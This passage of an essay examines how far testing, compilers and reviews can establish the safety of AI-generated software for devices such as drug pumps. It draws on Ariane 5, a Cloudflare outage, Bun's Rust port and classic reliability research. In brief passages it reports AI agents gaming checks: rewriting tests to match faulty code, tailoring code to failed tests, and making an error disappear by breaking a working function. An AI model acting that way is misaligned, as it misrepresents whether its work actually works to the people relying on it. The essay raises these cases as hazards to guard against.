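2. The routine tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The conversion failed and caused an error that the program, written in the language Ada, did not handle.
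3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters tore loose, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed.

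No step in this chain involves an illegal use of memory. The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anybody had checked this belief against the path Ariane 5 would fly. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the units' specification.

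No one tested the units with it either. The main flight simulations used software stand-ins for the two units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated sensor signals would have exposed the fault.

The specification was written on the assumption that failures would come from broken hardware, in which case it makes sense to switch off the failed unit and use the other one. A software fault affects both units, so the shutdown disabled two computers whose hardware was working. The Board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct, which is nearly the opposite of running a generated program because it seems to work.

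Rust's simplest way of converting the number would instead have returned 32,767, the largest value that fits, and the program would have kept running. That would have been harmless on Ariane 5, because nothing needed the result after lift-off. In a pump, the same behaviour could set a wrong rate without any warning.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A more recent failure, an outage at Cloudflare, involved Rust itself. Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of many websites. The software was not life-critical, but the same sequence of events could occur in a medical device. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, an account by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), reports that the outage began with a change to database permissions.

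Every five minutes, a query to this database produced a file for the software that distinguishes human visitors from bots. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so when the change gave it access to a second part, it returned many rows twice. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

The Rust code checked the limit, and the check reported an error. But the programmer had used an instruction that makes the program panic on an error, so the program stopped and visitors saw error pages. The database was changing over gradually, so for a while good files alternated with bad ones and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers at first suspected an attack. It took about three hours to get most traffic flowing.

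Some customers were still on an older version of the software. It received the same file and kept running, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real people.

The same bad file made one version stop and the other give wrong answers. For a website, the stop did more damage. In a pump, the better outcome depends on the drug. A patient can usually wait a few minutes for a painkiller, so the pump should stop and sound an alarm, but a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug could die if the pump stops. A memory-safe language makes software stop on many memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is usually an improvement, but the designers still have to decide what the device should do after the software stops.

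### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and the team kept having to fix use-after-free errors and memory leaks. In May 2026, AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

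Sumner first worked out a guide for translating each Zig pattern into Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked in parallel. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it, as instructed, seeing the change but not the first agent's reasoning.

Those reviewers caught memory errors that the Rust compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code passed memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. Rust's memory-safety guarantees don't extend to what C code does with memory it receives. By July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust (about 3.5%) were in unsafe blocks, and Bun also depends on several large C and C++ libraries.

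The agents could work out the correct behaviour from the old Zig program, which the new code was supposed to match, and from Bun's test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on either version. The suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on one platform. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all platforms, and he says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He also read a lot of the code alongside the original. The new code therefore had some verification, even though probably no person read most of its million lines.

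Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. All have since been fixed. That is about one for every 41,000 lines, a very good result, but the count includes only known differences between the versions, not faults they share.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one, the agents had put a necessary action inside a check that Rust removes from the version it builds for users, so the failure appeared only in that version. Another happened because an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original code had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's check stopped the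 program before it could write past the end of a list, so users got a crash instead of corrupted memory.

The team's continuous automatic testing of the parts of Bun that read files later turned up more defects. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 fixes, some perhaps for faults older than the port. By 19 July 2026, Willison had found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, while the general release of Bun was still a preview. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

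### A translation that changed the arithmetic

Even a single line of code can look the same in two languages and behave differently. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. All three returned the same obvious translation.

In C, such a number typically can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program adds one to that. The number might wrap round to a large negative value, or the program might crash. Python produces a bigger number. None of the models mentioned the difference. Trail of Bits argues that no model could translate the function exactly without knowing what its author expected to happen at the limit.

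Newer models might point this out, and most programmers would be happy with the Python version. The difference matters if another part of the system relies on the limit. A pump might count milliseconds and depend on the counter wrapping round after about 25 days, because the part that receives the count has room for only 32 bits. Python is memory-safe, and so is Rust, where by default the same addition panics in a debug build and wraps round in a release build.

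Trail of Bits also describes how Claude stopped a crash in one of the company's tools by rewriting a function that had been working correctly, but the tool's output was then empty. A reviewer noticed because he knew the tool and ran its tests. A vibe coder who had only pasted in the error message would have seen only that the error was gone.

### Why a new controller has no such oracle

The makers of a new pump or flight controller have no reference for correct behaviour like Bun's old version or GCC in Carlini's compiler project, so they have to work out that behaviour from their requirements. If they have misunderstood what patients or pilots need, their tests will contain the same mistake.

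A pump's correct behaviour also depends on things outside the program, such as a kinked tube or a nurse who changes the bag halfway through a dose. The test team has to simulate these, and any fault in the simulation can hide a fault in the pump. Bun's regressions did little harm because programmers encountered and reported them, but patients would be the ones exposed to faults in a new pump.

A maker translating an existing pump's software from C to Rust is in a much better position, because the old pump can serve as the oracle. But the new pump will inherit the old one's faults, and comparing their outputs may not reveal that the new one responds half a second later. The old program is also a reliable reference only for its previous use. If the Ariane 5 engineers had compared their software with Ariane 4's on Ariane 4 flights, they would have found no difference.

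### What memory safety adds to a safety argument

A device's maker has to argue from evidence that each way the device could hurt someone is either impossible or rare enough. In a C program, a mistake in the display menu can overwrite the drug rate, so every line is potentially dangerous. In safe Rust, the menu can change the rate only through routines that the dosing code provides, so reviewers can concentrate on the dosing code and those routines. In the earlier model of size, memory safety lowers both d, the number of defects per line, and f, the fraction of defects that are dangerous. The menu can still do harm by panicking or by taking up time that the dosing code needs, so the designers may have to run the two separately.

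This evidence is especially useful for AI-written code, because the compiler applies the same rules whoever wrote it. Makers can also instruct the compiler to reject any unsafe block in their own code, so nobody has to read the program to find them. Libraries need separate evidence, since many contain unsafe Rust or C.

All of this depends on the compiler being correct. If it leaves out a check or mistranslates a line, the program on the device will differ from the one the maker examined. Safety standards therefore call for evidence about the compiler. One way to provide it is tool qualification, which means showing that a development tool can be relied on. Ferrocene, from the German company Ferrous Systems, is a Rust compiler qualified for software in road vehicles and industrial equipment. Its qualification covers the translation of source code into machine code. Ferrocene would translate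 the faulty dose function above as written, and the pump would run at 5 millilitres an hour instead of 0.5.

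## What testing can show about rare fatal failures

The dose function that ran the pump ten times too fast would fail its first test. A tester would order 5 milligrams an hour, measure what comes out of the tube, and find 50. Testing works well on faults like this, which appear every time the program runs, but poorly on faults that appear once in a million hours. Those rare faults can still kill if enough patients depend on the program.

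The pump defect from the earlier example appeared about 44 times a year across 10,000 pumps. If the maker had first tested ten pumps for 1,000 hours each, the chance of seeing the defect would have been about 1%. The maker would most likely have seen no failures in testing, sold the pumps, and then had a failure roughly every eight days.

### Hours without a failure

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness in when a program fails comes from its surroundings. A pump's patients, nurses and power cuts produce an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and the program fails when it receives one that it handles wrongly.

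If a program fails on average λ times an hour, and that rate stays constant, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−λt). Now suppose a program has just run for t hours without failing. If its true rate were λ or higher, the chance of such a clean run would have been at most exp(−λt). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for t gives:

t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ

A maker who runs the program for 3/λ hours without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below λ. The confidence is 95% because a program with a rate of exactly λ would pass this test one time in 20. The probability that the program is good enough also depends on what we knew about it before the test, so it may not be 95%.

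| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One device, running nonstop | 10,000 devices, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Requiring 99% confidence raises the total only to 4.6/λ hours, but requiring a failure rate ten times lower makes the test ten times as long. If the program fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7/λ hours, assuming nobody changes the program in response.

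Some equipment, such as an airbag or a reactor's emergency shutdown system, acts only when something else goes wrong. Engineers test it by counting demands (the times it has to act) instead of hours. To support a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand, they need about 30,000 demands without a failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular with a target of fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation. Regulators based the number on the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft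 has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the one-in-10-million rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours.

The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a failure condition, which is something that happens to the aircraft, such as losing all pitch control, whatever the cause. It is not a target for a program, and designers can meet it by combining several less reliable parts that are unlikely to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini note that the figure also excludes software faults, which aviation standards handle by prescribing how makers develop and check the software.

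Littlewood and Strigini object to this exclusion. They argue that if the target comes from a risk analysis, it has to cover failures from every cause, including design, because a crash is just as harmful when software causes it. A program that can cause the condition on its own therefore has to be at least as reliable as the target.

One in a billion is a reasonable limit on catastrophic failure for an airliner system. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, a system that met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. But regulators have had to approve aircraft without being able to confirm that they meet this limit. The paper *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify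 the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

Other industries have adopted similar targets. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

### Finding and fixing bugs

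Developers usually repair the faults they find during testing, so the program improves as testing goes on. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable it has become.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They estimated that, if this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, for a program that handles ten inputs a second. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

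Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the most frequent faults appear first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that making the average time between failures 3.7 times longer took nearly 12 times as much testing in total. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing would almost certainly miss any particular fault of this kind, but with 10,000 copies running nonstop, it would appear about twice a year.

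An AI agent that runs tests and repairs errors follows the same process, but it can remove in an afternoon the faults that a human team would find in a month. The faults that remain are the ones its tests rarely or never trigger. Measuring how much of the code the tests ran doesn't reveal them either, because a line can work on one input and fail on another.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to estimate how much longer a program will last once it has run for a long time without failing. This method starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it using evidence.

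To represent someone who knows nothing about the program, they treat all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt₀), so the highest rates shrink the most. They then average the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates, weighted by their new plausibility. The result is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A pump that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. We would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

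Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers do know something about their programs. They consider an engineer who needs a 50% chance that the program will run without failing for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the engineer would have to believe before the test that this chance was already about 46%, so the test would add only about four percentage points.

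A good record with earlier programs can't justify much of this belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So if a maker has used an AI system to produce 20 controllers, all safe enough, there is still about a 1 in 22 chance that the next one isn't. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the maker knows the first 20 were safe enough, that the new controller is a similar job, and that the model behind the AI system hasn't changed.

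### Ways to get more test hours

The simplest way to speed up testing is to run many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would come after about 114 years. They thought the cost of fault-tolerant computers would rarely allow more than ten copies, but pumps are cheaper, and a manufacturer could test a warehouse full of them.

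Testing many pumps at once could support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ or even 10⁻⁷ if the pumps meet different conditions and the test checks what each one delivers. A hundred pumps that follow the same script on identical benches provide little more evidence than one. Pumps in hospitals meet varied conditions and accumulate hours quickly, but using them as the test exposes patients to the faults it is supposed to find.

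Simulation can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli considered a computer that can test ten inputs a second. If the real system also receives ten inputs a second, simulation saves no time, and testing to their target takes over a million years. If it receives one input an hour, testing takes 32 years, and if it receives one a day, 16 months. They concluded that acceleration could work for very slow systems but not for flight controls. They also pointed out that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

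Computers are much more powerful than they were in 1993. If 10,000 processors each simulate a pump at 100 times its real speed, they simulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but added that the main doubt then concerns the simulation and the test oracle. If there is a 1% chance that the simulation leaves out some condition in which the pump fails, no number of simulated hours will reduce that chance. More hours also won't reveal mistakes that the oracle shares with the program, as it may if the same model wrote both.

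Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, because shared failures could be too rare to show up in the test but common enough for the system to miss its reliability target. At higher failure rates, experiments can show that the assumption is wrong. In one they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Without independence, three versions that each fail on one input in a million could have as much as a 1% chance of failing together within an hour at one input a second.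 An AI could write all three versions cheaply, but versions from the same model seem especially likely to share errors.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Much depends on what they know besides the test results.

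Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge without claiming too much. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary Bayesian methods require an assessor to say how plausible every possible failure rate is, which hardly anyone can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two modest statements. Of all the prior beliefs that fit those statements, the method then uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

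Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Before any tests, the worst case for the other 10% is a system that always fails, so the assessor has to allow for a failure probability of about 10%. If the system then handles 1,000 realistic demands without failing, the assessor can rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining case is a system that fails about once in 870 demands, which is often enough to matter but rarely enough that it could easily have passed the tests. The expected failure probability is now at most one in 7,200. Someone who began with no knowledge of the system would expect about one in 1,000 after the same tests.

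The method can't take this assessor below one in 10,000, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor never claimed that the system was any better than that. To go lower, the assessor needs some confidence that the system is perfect, meaning that it never fails. Littlewood and Strigini argue that reviews and proofs naturally provide this evidence, since they are meant to show that there are no faults, not that faults are rare. Researchers are still extending the method, most recently in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

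The 90% figure is the weak point. An assessor might base it on how a team developed the software and what its analysis found, but with unverified generated code, there is very little to base it on.

### When the tests no longer apply

All these calculations assume that people use the same program the maker tested. If someone edits it, the earlier test hours were run on a different program. Most edits are probably harmless, but the compiler project described earlier showed how often an agent can break one feature while repairing another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence through testing is to run the repaired program for a long time. Even restarting the test from zero can be too lenient, because the failure that led to the repair is evidence that the program was worse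 than expected.

A maker who can show that an edit to the display cannot affect the dosing code may keep some of the evidence from earlier tests. Regenerating the whole program from its instructions loses nearly all of that evidence, since the model may write every part differently. Suppose a maker runs 100 test pumps nonstop and has an AI regenerate their software every Monday. Each version gets at most 16,800 hours of testing, enough to support a claim of no more than one failure per 5,600 hours. Even after ten years without a failure, the maker could not claim a lower rate for the current version.

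The tests also have to match real use. The auditors in Panama missed the fatal error because they did not test the program the way the physicists were using it. If a pump's alarm stays silent when a nurse changes the bag during a power cut, the pump could run for a million hours on a bench with steady power and never show the fault.

Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by testing a bridge with a heavier load than they expect it to carry, since a beam that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no equivalent test, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different result. A pump whose software works at 9 and 11 millilitres an hour can still fail at 10.

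### Three generated cruise-control functions

A recent experiment shows what passing a set of tests can and cannot establish. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, write adaptive cruise control software in C++. This software controls a car's throttle and brakes to keep a set distance from the car in front.

An automatic process checked that the code had the right structure and compiled, searched it for violations of coding rules, and tested it. The process sent errors back to the model, which tried again. Kirchner and Knoll recommend withholding the details of failed tests so that the model can't tailor its code to them. They ran the process three times and got three functions, which needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass every check. The tests accounted for about half the attempts.

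Each function then controlled a simulated car following another whose behaviour varied at random. The requirements included a normal following distance of 10 metres and a limit of 5 metres per second squared on acceleration and braking, except in emergency braking. All three functions stayed below the limit and kept a distance of about 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12.

These results are good evidence against gross faults, such as a function that accelerates when it should brake, but they provide hardly any evidence about rare ones. Kirchner and Knoll don't give a total for the simulated driving time, but if each function had driven for 100 hours without a failure, the 3/λ formula would support only the claim that its failure rate is below one in 33 hours. We also can't add the three functions' hours together, because they are different programs.

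A car takes one second to cover 10 metres at 36 kilometres an hour, but a third of a second at 108. Kirchner and Knoll used a rule from an international standard that the minimum distance must increase with speed, so a fixed 10 metres can be right only at fairly low speeds.

The repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a dangerous function has a 5% chance of passing a test, and a model submits 16 such functions independently, the probability that at least one passes is 56%. The attempts in the experiment weren't independent, because the model was revising its earlier code, but any process that keeps trying until something passes has this problem. A maker can reduce it by holding back some tests and using them only once, at the end.

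Kirchner and Knoll say the functions need real-world testing, and they plan to add mathematical guarantees. A newer model would probably need fewer attempts to write code that passes the same checks, but passing them would be no better evidence about rare failures.

### Better than human programmers

People also write software that kills. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, argues that demanding perfection from AI-driven development would hold it to a standard that human programmers never met. He writes that, as with self-driving cars, the system only has to be better than the human one. He sees no inherent barrier to this, but doesn't claim that it has happened yet. Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, is also optimistic about AI because he trusts neither AI nor people to write good code.

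This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to accept. It would be wrong to reject a pump that kills fewer patients than the existing one because it still kills some. Littlewood and colleagues note that regulators already make similar comparisons. The FDA has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before. If the existing system is bad enough, even a moderately reliable replacement can be a clear improvement. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as a possible example in 1993.

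It is hard to know whether the AI's program is better than a human's. For a drug pump, the right comparison is with a team that reviews, analyses and tests its code, not with an average programmer. Rašić himself says that people produce correct software by diligently following good practices, including exhaustive testing, rather than through intellect. Someone who runs unverified code has skipped those practices, so human fallibility is a poor excuse for running it.

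The severity of defects also matters, not just their number. Seemann distinguishes benign errors, such as a misaligned button, from serious ones, such as a fatal radiation overdose. An AI's program could have half as many defects as a human team's, 50 instead of 100, but twice as many that can kill, two instead of one.

Comparing deaths directly would take a very long time. Suppose the software in existing pumps causes one death in 100 million hours, and an AI's version causes half as many. To show with 95% confidence that the new version is better, the maker would need 300 million hours without a death. 10,000 pumps running 12 hours a day would take nearly seven years to reach that total. Even though the new version is twice as safe, there is a 78% chance that at least one death would occur in that time and the trial would fail. To have about an 80% chance of showing the improvement, the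 maker would need a trial that allows for some deaths and lasts about 1.9 billion hours. With the same pumps, this would take over 40 years, and about ten patients would die.

Researchers can compare human and AI programs much faster on common faults than on rare ones. But Butler and Finelli warn that experiments can show which of two development methods is better only at low or moderate levels of reliability. A method that leaves fewer common faults may not leave fewer of the faults that kill once in 100 million hours.

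Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much a belief that a replacement system is better can add to the evidence from testing. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that an old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After the new system has handled 1,000 demands without failing, the worst-case estimate of its failure probability is about one in 960. After 10,000, it is about one in 1,000, and further tests can't improve on that. The assessor can conclude that the new system is about as reliable as the old one was claimed to be, but not that it is more reliable.

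In another example, the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect. The estimate for the new system falls to about one in 27,000 after the same 10,000 demands, and it keeps falling as testing continues.

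## Why generated tests and overloaded reviewers are weak checks

All these calculations assume that every test result is right, so if the program delivered a fatal dose in a test, it would have been noticed. In some projects, AI agents now write the program and its tests and judge the results, and no person reads any of the code. Several experienced programmers defend this practice, and their case is better than it first sounds.

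### The case for leaving code unread

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use each of a company's computer systems. Three people there, including co-founder Justin McCarthy, formed an AI team in July 2025. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's two rules forbid people from writing code and from reviewing it.

StrongDM's AI team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. If tests sit alongside the program, an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code. So the team wrote "scenarios", each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the program can't see them (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*). Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective.

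Software can often do what a user wants in several ways, so a language model judges the outcome of each run. The team calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. If agents run 50 scenarios 200 times each and the judge accepts 9,900 of the 10,000 runs, satisfaction is 99%.

StrongDM's product also has to work with outside services such as Slack and Google Drive. The team had agents build simulated copies of six of them, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services. To keep the copies faithful, the team required them to work with popular public libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services. The libraries are an outside check because StrongDM's agents didn't write them.

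Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable programs, took a similar position in July 2026. In a post that Seemann reproduces, he said he read none of his agents' code, because not reading it was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and measurements of code quality.

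In *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, Goldsmith (2026) reports that in August Martin still "barely" looked at the code. One agent diagnosed problems, another fixed them and a third audited the fixes. Martin called the work productive but hard, and said it took all his engineering skill. Seemann writes that by October Martin had "walked back on his harness use", meaning his use of the apparatus around the agents. Seemann adds that what well-known programmers say about using AI can be out of date within months.

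In *Software 2.0*, the programmer Aaron Stannard is more specific about when code can go unread. He describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that works out the structure of computer commands. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide whether to run a command without asking its owner, so an error could let Netclaw do something nobody approved. Thousands of installations depend on ShellSyntaxTree, and Stannard rarely reviews its code.

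Stannard says three conditions make this possible. The program has a narrow job, and it gives up with a warning if a command is too complex to analyse. Checking it is quick, because it can work through thousands of example commands in under a minute. Feedback is also fast, because Stannard develops Netclaw too, tries each new version of the program in it, and adds tests for any faults he missed. He says that most projects don't meet these conditions and that people should read most AI-written code.

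A drug pump's rate control might meet the first condition. The second would be hard to meet, because nobody has a set of thousands of hospital situations that specifies how a new pump should behave in each. The third is the hardest to accept, because a fault missed by the pump's tests could affect a patient before the maker learned of it.

StrongDM's hidden scenarios are a much better check than trying a program out, but McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached customers. The method also depends on the judging agents not making the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the program.

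### When the test repeats the mistake

Suppose an agent treats a 1% drug solution as containing 1 milligram per millilitre, as in the faulty dose function described earlier. It writes the function and then a test. The test checks that an order for 10 milligrams an hour from a 2% solution gives a pump rate of 5 millilitres an hour. The function returns 5, so the test passes, although the correct rate is 0.5.

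The agent could write a thousand more tests with other doses, and the function would pass them all. The tests would also run every line of the function.

Mutation testing, one of Martin's constraints, wouldn't help here either. A mutation testing tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and checks whether the tests fail. If it changes the division in the dose function to a multiplication, the result becomes 20 instead of 5, and the test fails. The tests would get a good score because they detect changes in what the function does, even though the function was already wrong.

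A human tester who measured the liquid would find this fault at once. A second agent might find it too, if it used the right conversion. But Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that in StrongDM's method the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. A human tester is useful because their assumptions and oversights differ from those of the code's author, and the essay argues that this difference shrinks when one model does both jobs.

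Engineers debated a similar question in the 1980s. Some proposed having two teams write the same program separately and running both on huge numbers of inputs. They would treat matching outputs as correct, so nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand. This works only if the two programs rarely produce the same wrong output.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project.

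Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already handled several million test cases. They estimated that a million such cases might represent about 20 years of real use.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

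Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

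Separating the programmers did not prevent them from making the same mistakes. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may be better at removing mistakes that only one person makes, so shared mistakes are more likely to remain. If so, two agents that test their work thoroughly could have fewer faults, but a larger proportion of those faults would be shared.

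The experiment was controversial. The programmers were students, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) adds that the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic often masks internal errors that then appear in several programs at once. In a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and much more testing, a group of three programs that voted on each output failed about 13 times less often than a single program. In a NASA experiment, the improvement was only fourfold.

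Bishop also found that the specification was the main source of shared faults in most early experiments. In one, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software to protect a nuclear reactor, and every fault found by comparing their programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Giving three AI models the same vague instruction can lead to shared faults in the same way.

### Why separate authors fail together

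In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) use a simple model to explain why independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. They consider all the programs that people might write to one specification. For each input, θ is the fraction of those programs that fail on it, so θ is near 0 for easy inputs and near 1 for inputs that nearly everyone gets wrong.

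If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ × θ. Over all the inputs the programs will meet in use, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which we can write as:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The average of θ, E[θ], is the chance that a single program fails. If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail would be E[θ]². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and adds to that chance. Var(θ) is zero only if every input is equally hard, so independently written programs will almost never fail independently.

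Suppose half of all programs fail on the same 1% of inputs, and no program fails on the rest. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If failures were independent, the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail would be 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is 100 times higher.

Voting doesn't help in this example. Each of three programs has an even chance of failing on a hard input, so at least two of them fail half the time. The group therefore fails on 0.5% of all inputs, as often as a single program. If the programs' failures were independent across all inputs, the group would fail on only about one in 13,000. If each program had a 60% chance of failing on a hard input, the group would fail on 65% of hard inputs, which is worse than a single program.

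The model also suggests a remedy. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to programs that people develop by different methods, A and B, each with its own θ. The chance of a joint failure is then:

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, both methods fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent.

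The same formula applies to a program and its check if θ_A is the chance that the program is wrong on an input and θ_B is the chance that the check misses the error. A maker would therefore want a check that tends to fail on different inputs than the program does. Measuring the liquid a pump delivers is a good example, because the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about percentages.

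### How often AI models make the same mistakes

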